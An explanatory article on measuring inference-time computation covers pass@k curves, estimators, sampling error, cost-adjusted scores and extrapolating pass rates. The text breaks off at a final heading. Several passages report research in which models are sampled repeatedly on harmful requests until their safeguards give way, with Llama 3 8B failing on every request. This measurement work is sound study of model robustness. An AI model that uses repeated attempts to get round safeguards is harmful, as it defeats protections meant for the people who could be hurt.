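# Measuring inference-time computation: metrics that penalise waste, compared with pass-rate scaling curves

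## What does it mean to measure a model's use of extra computation?

Inference-time computation, which many researchers call test-time compute, is the computation a trained AI model uses while it answers a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Models often score higher on tests of mathematics, programming or computer security when they can use more of it, by reasoning for longer or by trying several times. A test score therefore depends partly on how much computation the evaluator let the model use. Some evaluators account for this by publishing a curve of success against the amount used, while others publish one number that rises with correct answers and falls with the tokens or money used to produce them.

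### Tokens, reasoning models and effort

The usual unit of inference-time computation is the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. A language model writes its output one token at a time, and each token takes another round of computation, so longer outputs use more computation.

Take a small mathematics problem: how many positive integers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5? A hasty solver starts with 999 numbers, removes the 499 multiples of 2 and the 199 multiples of 5, and writes down 301. That is wrong, because the 99 multiples of 10 went out twice. Putting them back once gives 400. Suppose that a model's short answer runs to 60 tokens and usually stops at 301, while its long answer runs to 600 tokens, goes back over the subtraction and usually arrives at 400. (The token counts and success rates are invented, and current models would find the problem trivial.)

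Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their working at length before giving a final answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the reasoning model o1, credits reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) with teaching the model to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when one fails. The user may see only a summary of this working but pays for all of it. In an example from *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, on OpenAI's developer forum, a user is billed for about 3,300 output tokens when the model reasons for 3,000 tokens and then returns a 300-token answer. Reasoning can be much longer than this. Rybin (2026), in *On LLM Math Capabilities*, estimates that ten minutes of reasoning at a typical 50 tokens per second comes to 30,000 tokens.

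Users commonly control the amount of computation through a setting called reasoning effort. Its values in OpenAI's developer documentation run from "none" to "max", though not every model supports all of them, and Anthropic offers a similar control for its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks at low effort and almost always reasons at high effort, the default. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that, in the company's coding tool, effort also affects how many files Claude reads, how much it verifies, and how far it gets through a task before checking in with the user. An evaluator who compares low, medium and high effort is therefore varying the amount of checking as well as reasoning, and has not fixed the number of tokens at any level. A budget, by contrast, is the most tokens, money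 or time that an evaluation allows for a task, and a model that reaches it has to stop.

### One long attempt or several short ones

A model could use 600 tokens on the divisibility problem to write one long answer (serial scaling) or ten separate short ones (parallel scaling). In serial scaling, each step can build on the steps before it, so the model may detect the double subtraction. Parallel scaling generates the ten attempts independently, in the hope that at least one avoids the mistake. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) also describes hybrids, which branch into several candidate solutions, discard the weak ones and continue from the rest.

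Whether serial reasoning or parallel attempts make better use of 600 tokens depends on the task. According to lecture slides from Stanford's reinforcement learning course CS224R (2026), serial reasoning eventually keeps the user waiting too long, while parallel attempts finish sooner but get less out of the same computation. Rybin's comparison supports the second point, though only for one geometry problem, Paul Erdős's unit distance problem. OpenAI (2026) had measured how often its models solved it with varying amounts of inference-time computation, and Rybin found that success grew faster with longer reasoning than it would with repeated independent attempts. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked at several benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* and found that parallel attempts helped most on plain question answering and least on tasks where the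 model works with tools in an environment that keeps its state from one step to the next.

Parallel scaling adds the difficulty of choosing among the answers. Suppose six of the ten short answers give 301, three give the correct answer, 400, and one gives 500. A marker with the answer key would count the problem as solved, but a majority vote would return 301. If each short answer independently has a 30% chance of being right, ten of them will include a right answer about 97% of the time, but a majority vote will usually return the more common wrong answer.

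A verifier decides which attempt is correct. For code, it can be a set of unit tests, which run the program and check its output. For formal mathematics, it can be a proof checker. Elsewhere, it is often another model. Zhang and colleagues therefore separate coverage, the likelihood that at least one attempt is correct, from the quality of the method that selects an answer.

The gap between the two can be large. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested a version of OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, on 164 programming problems. With one attempt per problem, the model solved 37.7% of them. With 100 attempts per problem and unit tests to pick out a working program, it solved 77.5%. When the researchers instead picked the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%. The other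 99 attempts therefore added about 40 percentage points with the tests and about 7 without them.

Results for o1 show a milder version of this. On the 2024 AIME, a competition exam for strong American high-school students, OpenAI reported 74% with a single attempt per problem, 83% when taking the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. The extra attempts raised the score even though neither selection method used an answer key. Scores also depend on how often a system may consult the verifier. OpenAI tested a programming model built on o1 on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants can submit 50 programs per problem for marking. The model scored 213 points when a selection strategy chose the 50, and would have averaged 156 with a random choice. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above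 the gold-medal threshold, without a selection strategy.

A verifier can also give feedback while the model is still working. McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers within one long attempt. In one condition, the model was told after each submission whether it was correct. In the other, it received only an acknowledgement and had to judge for itself whether it had finished. Few users could tell a model whether each answer is correct, so the two sets of results describe different abilities even where the token counts match.

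### Three quantities under one name

Someone who says that a model "scales well" may mean that it scores highly when given a lot of computation, that its score rises steeply as computation increases, or that it needs little computation to get correct answers. A model can easily have one of these properties without the others. The table gives invented figures for two models that attempt the divisibility problem many times, with short answers and with long ones.

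| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with 60 tokens | 30% | 75% |
| Correct with 600 tokens | 80% | 80% |
| Gain from the extra 540 tokens | 50 points | 5 points |
| Tokens per correct answer, short answers | 200 | 80 |
| Tokens per correct answer, long answers | 750 | 750 |

The models tie on performance at 600 tokens, and B is far ahead at 60. A scores ten times higher on improvement because it starts lower. The last two rows divide the length of an attempt by its chance of success, which gives the average number of tokens used per correct answer if someone can recognise the failures and try again. By that measure, both models do worse with long answers, even though A's accuracy more than doubles. Short answers are therefore better for a user who can easily check and retry, but a user who gets one chance should choose a long answer.

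A July 2026 note on metrics from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, draws much the same distinctions. It lists the score at a fixed level of spending, the returns to further spending, and the spending needed to reach a fixed score, and it treats cost per success as related to the last of these. If spending more barely changes the result, METR considers it enough to report the score at a reasonable level of spending. If returns stay high, there is no natural spending level at which to measure the score, and the returns themselves become worth reporting.

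A model's accuracy score doesn't show how long the model took to reach its answers. *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that each give a few worked examples of a rule to infer. On the public set, o1-preview scored 21.2% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21%, but o1-preview took an average of 4.2 minutes per task and Claude took 0.3. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, concluded that there is "no objective way to report a single benchmark score" once the computation can vary.

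### Curves and single scores

A pass-rate curve plots the share of problems a model solves against the attempts, tokens or money it used. When attempts are on the horizontal axis, the height is usually pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over problems. When tokens are on the axis, evaluators typically set a generous budget and record how many problems the model has solved by each point along the way. The curve's height shows performance at a given budget, and its slope shows how much performance improves with a larger one. The curve also shows whether performance had levelled off before the budget ran out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *More compute, more capability* (McFadyen et al.) stresses that if the curve was still rising, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The drawback is that curves may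 not give a single ranking of models, because two curves can cross, and the better model then depends on the budget.

The other family consists of single scores that penalise waste. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, asked to add 2 and 3, worked out the answer 13 times in 901 tokens, although it first got it right after 39. Accuracy alone would count this as a success, but a score for the share of useful tokens is 4.3%. Other scores divide cost by the chance of success or subtract a penalty for spending. *ARISE* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that follows each problem from one level of effort to the next and subtracts more when a correct answer is lost than it adds when one is gained. Such losses matter because of negative scaling, a fall in accuracy when a model has more computation. A single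 score produces a ranking, but it depends on someone's decision about how many tokens a correct answer is worth. METR says an expenditure-adjusted score requires one to be "opinionated" about that.

### How the measures arrived

The earliest of these metrics was pass@k, which Chen, Tworek and colleagues took from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues. They made it prominent in July 2021, when they reported that the main Codex model solved 28.8% of their problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. In September 2024 OpenAI published o1 with a chart on which accuracy rose steadily with thinking time, though each equal gain required multiplying the computation. A day later ARC Prize predicted that many more such charts would follow. A slope metric, which averages the change in accuracy per extra token across the points of a scaling curve, appeared in January 2025. Yin and colleagues objected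 to it in October 2025, when they introduced ARISE. They argued that an average over all problems hides the ones a model got right with less computation but gets wrong with more, and that when accuracy falls, the slope metric gives the better value to the model that used more tokens during the decline. In 2026 several evaluators called for curves instead. McFadyen and colleagues asked in June that evaluations report capability as a function of inference-time computation, and AISI took the same position. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at that year's ICML machine-learning conference, Brown argued that single-number benchmarks obscure trends in both capability and safety. METR's note followed in July and catalogued both curves and cost-adjusted scores, without generally recommending one over the other.

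## How is a pass-rate curve built, and what does its shape show?

A pass-rate curve over attempts starts from a single problem. Let p be the probability that one attempt at it is correct. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one is correct is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that gets the divisibility problem right 30% of the time has a pass@1 of 30%, a pass@2 of 51% and a pass@5 of 83%. A further attempt cannot undo an earlier success, so pass@k never falls as k grows.

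The pass@k of a whole benchmark is the average of this quantity over its problems. Averaging p first and then applying the formula gives a higher number. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, which the model solves 90% and 10% of the time. With two attempts, it solves them with probability 99% and 19%, so pass@2 is 59%. The average p is 50%, and applying the formula to that gives 75%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, for two or more attempts, averaging p first overestimates pass@k whenever problems differ in difficulty.

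### Estimating the curve from a limited number of attempts

An evaluator does not know p and has to estimate the curve from a sample of attempts. The simplest way is to make k attempts at each problem and count the problems with at least one success, but the result can vary a lot from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead made n attempts per problem, where n is at least k, counted the c correct ones, and estimated pass@k for that problem as

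1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct answer.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at the divisibility problem and two of them are correct. Five attempts form ten different pairs, and three of those pairs consist of two failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 70%. Putting c/n = 40% into the first formula gives 1 − 0.6² = 64%, which is too low because the calculation also counts pairs in which the same failed attempt appears twice.

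The c/n method underestimates pass@k on average. Suppose the true p is 50%, so that pass@2 is 75%, and the evaluator makes only two attempts. Both fail a quarter of the time, one succeeds half of the time, and both succeed a quarter of the time. The c/n method gives 0%, 75% and 100% in those cases, which averages 62.5%. The method of Chen and colleagues gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which averages 75%. They prove that their estimate is right on average for any n of at least k, and report that the c/n method is still too low when n is more than five times k. Under the c/n method, a model could therefore seem to improve only because its evaluator took more samples.

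One set of n attempts gives every point on the curve up to k = n. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the estimator is undefined for k > n, so an evaluator has to extrapolate.

The curve also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. More randomness makes the attempts more varied, which helps when k is large because only one attempt has to succeed. A curve drawn at a single temperature therefore usually understates what the model can do at one end or the other.

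### Ten thousand attempts per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) extended these curves to 10,000 attempts per problem. Two of Meta's Llama 3 models made that many attempts at each problem in four sets: school-level word problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), formal proofs (MiniF2F-MATH) and competitive programming (CodeContests). A DeepSeek model made up to 250 attempts at each problem in a fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real bug reports and requests from software projects.

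Coverage, the paper's name for pass@k, rose on all five tasks. The DeepSeek model went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, above the 43% scored by the best single-attempt system at the time. Much weaker models improved too. Pythia-160M, a very small model for its time, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. On CodeContests, however, every Pythia model still had zero coverage after 10,000 attempts.

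The researchers fitted most of the curves with an exponentiated power law, in which coverage after k attempts is approximately exp(a·k^b). For a rising curve, a and b are both negative. With the invented values a = −2.3 and b = −0.3, coverage is 10% after one attempt, 32% after ten, 56% after 100, 75% after 1,000 and 86% after 10,000. The law is only a description of the data, and it fits some curves badly, most visibly the smaller Llama model's curve on MiniF2F-MATH.

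Some of these successes could have been lucky guesses, since the mathematics graders checked only the final answer. Brown and colleagues read the working behind 105 correct GSM8K answers and judged more than 90% of it valid, including most of the working on problems that the model rarely solved. The programming tests were less reliable, because in 35 of the 122 CodeContests problems that came with Python solutions, they rejected some solutions listed as correct. Extra attempts at those problems therefore partly gave the model more chances to match a faulty test.

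On GSM8K and MATH, Brown and colleagues also tried selecting answers without the answer key. They chose the most common answer, the answer rated highest by a reward model (a model trained to score responses), or the winner of a vote weighted by those ratings. As the number of attempts on MATH increased from 100 to 10,000, the smaller Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the largest improvement from any of these selection methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The methods plateau beyond several hundred attempts according to the paper's abstract, but at around 100 according to its detailed results.

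Majority voting levels off because the vote settles on the model's most common answer, right or wrong. Bay and Yearick reanalysed the GSM8K data for the smaller Llama model and found that coverage was nearly 100%, while majority voting reached 87%. A reward model can do better or worse than a vote, depending on how well it ranks answers. A user without a reliable verifier therefore can't achieve most of the pass rates that a pass@k curve shows at large k.

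### Why many fast curves average to a slow one

The chance that all k attempts at a single problem fail falls exponentially as k grows. If p is 50%, for example, each further attempt halves it. The average failure rate across a benchmark often falls much more slowly, as a power law, in proportion to k^(−b) for some positive b. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference by the spread of difficulty across problems.

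Two invented benchmarks with the same pass@1 illustrate the effect. In one, every problem has p = 50%. In the other, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average of (1 − p)^k is 1/(k + 1).

| Attempts per problem | Unsolved, every p = 50% | Unsolved, p spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 99 | practically 0% | 1% |

After 99 attempts, the model has almost certainly solved every problem on which it had at least a 10% chance. The unsolved problems are mostly those with p near or below 1%, which make up about 1% of the evenly spread benchmark. The average failure rate at k attempts therefore depends on how many problems have p of roughly 1/k or less.

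Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, for large k and under mild mathematical conditions, the negative logarithm of average coverage falls as k^(−b) if and only if the density of problems with success probability p is proportional to p^(b − 1) near p = 0. When coverage is high, this negative logarithm nearly equals the failure rate. An even spread is the special case b = 1, and a smaller b means more problems with success probabilities near zero. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows in its restatement of the theorem that failure falls faster than any power of k if such problems are rare enough.

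The data broadly fit the theorem. Schaeffer and colleagues found the right kind of tail for Pythia models on 128 MATH problems, and for several leading models on 159 harmful requests, where "success" meant getting past the model's safeguards. The exception was Llama 3 8B on the harmful requests. Its safeguards failed on every request within the permitted attempts, so it had no tail of hard cases, and its curve rose faster than a power law would. However, the theorem concerns very large k, and a limited sample generally cannot show which kind of tail a benchmark has. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) construct two distributions of difficulty that match perfectly at 64 attempts per problem, though failure follows a power law in one and eventually falls exponentially in the other.

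Levi (2024) had already given a shorter derivation of a power law in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*. Levi assumed that failure probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and allowed for problems that the model can never solve. Fitting this to the data of Brown and colleagues gave an exponent of about 0.35. At that exponent, each halving of the remaining failures takes about seven times as many total attempts.

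Levi also showed that the same curves fit a quite different model, in which all problems are equally hard but successive attempts increasingly resemble earlier ones, so each adds less than a fresh attempt would. The shape of a curve cannot show which explanation is right, but other evidence favours differences in difficulty. Brown and colleagues generated their attempts independently. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions of another language model on 500 mathematics problems and found that its success rate on a given problem hardly changed between sessions.

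### What a straight line on a logarithmic axis means

Charts of these curves usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step multiplies the number of attempts or tokens by the same factor, often ten. In the invented example of the fitted law, coverage rises by 22 points, then 24, then 19 over three tenfold steps, so the curve looks nearly straight. But the first gain takes 9 extra attempts per problem and the third takes 900. On an ordinary axis running to 1,000 attempts, the curve would rise steeply at the far left and then flatten.

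The philosopher Toby Ord made this point about OpenAI's o1 chart in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). A logarithmic horizontal axis makes progress look steady even when it takes exponentially more computation, whereas the logarithmic vertical axis that scientists more often use makes exponential progress look steady. Ord also noted that the curves of Brown and colleagues, which come from repeated attempts alone, look nearly straight between about 20% and 80%, as o1's did. A straight line is therefore no evidence that a model uses its computation more cleverly than simple repetition would. Ord guessed that o1 did, but the chart could not show by how much because its computation axis had no numbers.

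A problem with success probability p takes 1/p attempts to solve on average. *DecompRL* (2026), a paper on code generation, uses this to interpret the coverage curve as a distribution of problem difficulty. On a logarithmic axis, a straight stretch means that each tenfold range of difficulty contains about as many problems as the last. It doesn't show that progress will continue, because no curve can pass 100%. The shape also depends on the benchmark, since adding a batch of nearly impossible problems would flatten the curve without any change in the model.

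Comparing two models requires curves that cover some of the same range of computation. The published results for OpenAI's o1 and o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles included no budget at which both models had run. Many people took o3's much higher score as a measure of progress, but Ord pointed out that even its low-computation version used more than ten times as much computation as the low-computation version of o1, and that OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the puzzles. Ord recommends plotting a new model over a range that overlaps with the old one's, next to curves for brute-force repetition and for people.

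On such a chart, Ord would count a steeper slope or a higher plateau as substantial progress, and a shift to the left as less, since it lowers cost only by a constant factor. Brown and colleagues found that models from one family tend to have curves of the same shape, set apart horizontally, so much of the difference between small and large models is the lesser kind of progress by Ord's standard. But shifts to the left add up. Using figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, Ord estimated that the cost of a given result falls about fourfold a year, which would make a tenfold increase in computation affordable in under two years. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a related argument by Ord, also emphasises how fast the cost of reaching a given capability falls. A steep cost curve is therefore a good guide to what the next few points cost today,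 but not to their cost in a few years.

### From attempts per problem to total spending

The number of attempts is an awkward measure of cost because an attempt costs far more with some models than with others. On SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues found that five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems for about 11 dollars in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for 51 dollars. Pass@k also counts the same number of attempts for every problem, although anyone with a verifier would stop once a problem was solved.

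Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) propose a measure called coverage@cost in *More Bang for the Buck* to deal with both difficulties. It is the expected number of different problems solved for a given total budget of attempts, tokens or dollars. It depends on how the user divides the budget among problems, as well as on the model.

One policy is to work in rounds, attempting each unsolved problem once per round. Meir and colleagues show how to convert an ordinary pass@k curve into coverage@cost for this policy. With N problems, the model solves about N × pass@n of them in n rounds. The number of attempts is N times the sum of the shares of problems still unsolved at the start of each round. For 100 problems with the even spread of difficulty in the table above, nine rounds solve 90 problems and take 100 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9), or about 283 attempts. Making nine attempts at every problem would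 solve the same number but take 900 attempts.

Another policy is to stay with each problem until it is solved. If the power-law exponent is below 1, as it commonly is, the average number of attempts per problem is infinite, because a few nearly impossible problems use up the budget. The number of problems solved grows only as the budget raised to the power of that exponent. Meir and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B on the programming problems of Chen and colleagues. At that value, doubling a large budget would increase the number of problems solved by only about 27%.

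Meir and colleagues prove that one attempt per round is the best policy among those that rely on independent attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, it reached the same coverage as the stay-until-solved policy at between one-eighteenth and one-thirty-eighth of the cost. The savings are this large partly because the stay-until-solved policy sets no limit on attempts at a problem, which few users would allow. They also report that Llama 3.1 8B was the cheapest of three models in dollars at every level of coverage, but they ran it in rounds and ran the two larger models on each problem until it was solved. A fair ranking by coverage@cost would use the same policy for every model.

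## How many samples does a pass-rate curve need?

An evaluator who reports pass@k has to choose k, the number of attempts the score allows per problem, and n, the number of attempts to sample from the model for each problem. The standard estimator requires n to be at least k. Changing k changes which ability the score reflects, while a larger n makes the estimate more precise.

### How the choice of k can reverse a ranking

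*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three problems. Model 1 solves them with probabilities of 0.1%, 70% and 90%, and model 2 with probabilities of 5%, 10% and 25%.

| Attempts allowed (k) | pass@k, model 1 | pass@k, model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 13% |
| 5 | 67% | 47% |
| 10 | 67.0% | 66.5% |
| 11 | 67.0% | 69.2% |
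| 100 | 70% | 99.8% |

Model 1 almost always solves two of the problems within five attempts and then makes hardly any progress on the third. Model 2 is worse on both of those but has a realistic chance on all three, and it takes the lead at k = 11. (Wang and colleagues put the crossover at roughly 20, but their formula gives 11.)

Real models also change rank as the number of attempts grows. Wang and colleagues compared four models, none of them a reasoning model, on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competitive programming problems. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 was narrowly first with one attempt, at 41.4%, but narrowly last with 200, at 53.2%. GPT-4o rose from 41.3% to 60.6%. They attribute such differences to diversity, since a model that keeps writing variations of the same wrong program gains little from more attempts. Training can have a similar effect. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*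 (2026) warns that reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256, and therefore reports the curve at k = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256.

### Cover@τ and the weight on unreliable successes

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, analyse these reversals with Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ. A low τ includes problems that the model solves only occasionally, and a high τ includes only those that it solves reliably. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

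pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) · Cover@τ dτ

The weights k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) form the Beta(1, k) distribution, whose mean is 1/(k + 1). With one attempt, every threshold has the same weight. With 11 attempts the mean threshold is about 8%, and with 100 it is about 1%.

In the three-problem example, model 2 has a higher Cover@τ than model 1 only at thresholds between 0.1% and 5%, where it covers all three problems and model 1 covers two. That range has 5% of the weight at k = 1, 42% at k = 11 and 90% at k = 100. Model 1 is ahead at every threshold between 10% and 90%, but those thresholds have almost no weight when k is large.

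As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of problems that the model has any chance of solving, including by guessing. One of the test sets that Dragoi and colleagues used has only 30 possible answers. Guessing uniformly among them would give a pass@100 of 97%, but a Cover@τ of zero at any threshold above 3.3%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they started from, reached 100% on this set with 8,192 attempts.

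They also compared several ways of training that model further, and the best one depended on the threshold. On a set of integration problems, the model trained with a method called GRPO had the highest pass@1. It solved 66% of the problems at least 20% of the time, compared with 62% for a model trained with KL-Cov. But it solved 49% of them at least 80% of the time, compared with 56% for the KL-Cov model.

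The right k therefore depends on the use. Pass@10 suits someone who can run unit tests on ten programs and keep one that passes, while pass^k, the probability that all k attempts are correct, suits someone who needs the model to succeed every time. In the three-problem example, pass^10 is 13% for model 1 and practically zero for model 2. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) recommends considering both measures, pass@k as an optimistic bound and pass^k as a pessimistic one.

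### Sampling error when n is close to k

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of 30 problems on each attempt, so its true pass@10 is 40%. If the evaluator makes exactly ten attempts per problem, there is only one group of ten, so the estimate for each problem is either 0 or 1. Kazdan and colleagues show that the variance for one problem is (1 − p)^k − (1 − p)^(2k), which is 0.24 for p = 0.05 and k = 10. Over 30 problems, this gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points. A second model with a true pass@10 of 50% would score lower than the first about a fifth of the time.

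With more attempts, the estimator averages over many different groups of ten. The standard error in this example falls to 5.9 points with 20 attempts per problem and 2.5 points with 100. Using the same 3,000 attempts on 300 problems of this kind, ten each, would give a standard error of 2.8 points. Adding problems and adding attempts per problem therefore reduce noise about equally here, provided that k is no larger than n.

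Evaluators can calculate the error before running anything. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives an exact formula for a single problem, and *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) uses the largest possible error for any p. Setting n equal to k is still common. *Guided-RLVR* (2026), a paper on training methods, reports pass@128 from 128 attempts at each problem in 30-problem sets from the AIME competition. The worst-case standard error for such a score is 9 points, so the 95% margin of error is about 18 points either way. The same attempts would give pass@1 with a standard error of at most 0.8 points. The worst case for pass@128 requires every problem to have about an even chance of being solved within 128 attempts, so the actual error is probably smaller.

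These figures describe only the randomness of the model's attempts. If the evaluator wants to generalise to other problems of the same kind, the choice of problems adds further error.

Problems that the model never solves cause the most trouble. After ten failures in ten attempts, the standard estimate is zero for every k up to 10. But a model whose chance of success per attempt, p, is 26% would fail ten times in a row 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence p could be as high as 26%. Pass@100 is practically 100% at that value and zero at p = 0, so ten failures barely constrain it. Even 100 straight failures are compatible with a pass@100 of 95%, and lowering the upper limit on pass@100 to 26% takes about 1,000.

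### Why more problems cannot replace more attempts

Singh and Singh prove that when k is greater than n, even infinitely many problems generally cannot make up for having few attempts per problem.

One sample per problem (n = 1) is not enough to estimate pass@2. Suppose a model tries each of a million problems once and solves half of them. It might have a 50% chance on every problem, or it might always solve half of the problems and never solve the rest. The results would look the same, but pass@2 is 75% in the first case and 50% in the second. A second attempt at each problem would distinguish the two cases, because the share of problems solved on both attempts estimates the average of p², where p is the model's chance of solving a given problem. That average is 25% in the first case and 50% in the second.

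The same reasoning applies at every n. The share of problems on which two attempts both succeed gives the average of p², the share on which three attempts all succeed gives the average of p³, and so on. These averages are the moments of the difficulty distribution. With n attempts per problem, the evaluator can learn the first n moments and nothing else. But pass@k depends on moments up to the k-th. Pass@3, for instance, is three times the average of p, minus three times the average of p², plus the average of p³. So for any k above n, different distributions can produce identical results but have different values of pass@k. Some exceptional results do determine the whole curve. For example, if two attempts at the same problem always had the same outcome, every p would have to be 0 or 1.

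Singh and Singh also calculated how much this matters in practice, using the 10,000 attempts per problem that Brown and colleagues published. They asked which values of pass@1000 are compatible with the results of 16 or 64 attempts per problem. The table shows their failure rates converted to pass rates.

| Model and problems | Possible pass@1000, n = 16 | Possible pass@1000, n = 64 | Value from 10,000 attempts |
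|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 83.2–99.9% | 93.2–93.4% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 92.5–99.997% | 96.8–96.9% | 96.9% |
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 99.5–99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, CodeContests | 22.5–49.7% | 28.7% | 28.7% |

Singh and Singh stress in their abstract that the share of unsolved problems is uncertain by a factor of up to 2,600. That figure comes from the larger model on MATH, where the share could be anything from 0.003% to 7.55%, a range of less than 8 points in pass rate. The CodeContests interval is 27 points wide, although the failure rates at its two ends differ by a factor of only 1.5.

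The narrow ranges at n = 64 are encouraging but may not generalise. They require the evaluator to know the distribution of results exactly, as if the benchmark had infinitely many similar problems. Their width also depends on the whole distribution of difficulty. On GSM8K, a single problem with a success rate of 0.13% accounts for all the failures that matter, and every other problem has a rate above 20%, so it is easy to isolate from the results. In a test with invented benchmarks, Singh and Singh kept the nine hardest problems the same and varied only the 119 easier ones, which changed the relative width of the interval at n = 16 by a factor of 28.

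### Extrapolating with a Beta distribution

Evaluators who can't draw k samples per problem have to assume something about how difficulty is distributed. A common method is to plot pass@k against k on log-log axes, fit a straight line and extend it. Kazdan and colleagues object that all the points come from the same attempts, that some are much noisier than others, and that a power law may hold only for values of k beyond the data. In their tests, the extended line often predicted pass rates above 100%.

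Like Levi, they instead describe the difficulty of the problems with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters are α and β. The number of successes per problem then follows what is called a Beta-Binomial distribution, and they choose the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. The predicted share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is

1 − pass@k = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

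With α = β = 1, difficulty is evenly spread, pass@1 is 50% and pass@100 is 99%. With α = β = 0.5, pass@1 is still 50%, but pass@100 is only 94% because more of the problems are very easy or very hard. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) shows that at large k the unsolved share follows a power law with exponent α. A long extrapolation therefore depends mostly on the hardest problems, on which the evaluator has seen the fewest successes.

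For this reason Kazdan and colleagues also sample adaptively, though not in the same way as ARISE. They give each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and break ties by choosing the one with the fewest attempts. Telling a very hard problem from an impossible one matters for estimating pass@1000, whereas a success rate of 25% gives practically the same result as one of 75%.

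They tested the method on recorded data with 10,000 attempts at each of roughly 100 to 200 problems, covering programming, mathematics and attempts to get past a model's safeguards. They used a small part of the data to predict pass@k for k between 10 and 1,000. Across models and datasets, their predictions were closer to the recorded rates than those of the other methods. For some models, the mean squared error was more than ten times lower, so a typical error was less than a third as large. They could not isolate the benefit of adaptive sampling on these data, so the evidence for it comes mainly from simulations.

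One simulation had 64 problems of evenly spread difficulty and only 256 attempts in total. The new method's estimates of pass@1000 had a mean squared error of 0.000017 with the same number of attempts at each problem and 0.000006 with adaptive sampling, which are typical errors of about 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points. An earlier way of fitting a Beta distribution, from Schaeffer and colleagues, was typically off by 17 and 5 points. But the test favoured the new method, because an even spread is itself a Beta distribution.

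Real benchmarks need not follow a Beta distribution. Singh and Singh fitted Beta-Binomial models to the results that 64 attempts per problem would produce in their four cases. The predictions of pass@1000 were off by 0.2 to 4 percentage points, which may be good enough for comparing pass rates. But the smallest error, on GSM8K, was also the largest in relative terms. The fitted model predicted that about one problem in 100,000 would remain unsolved, when the best estimate was about one in 500. Such an error would be serious for someone estimating how many harmful requests a language model still refuses after 1,000 tries. Singh and Singh recommend publishing these forecasts with the range of values that the data allow without the Beta assumption.

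### Ranking models by average success instead

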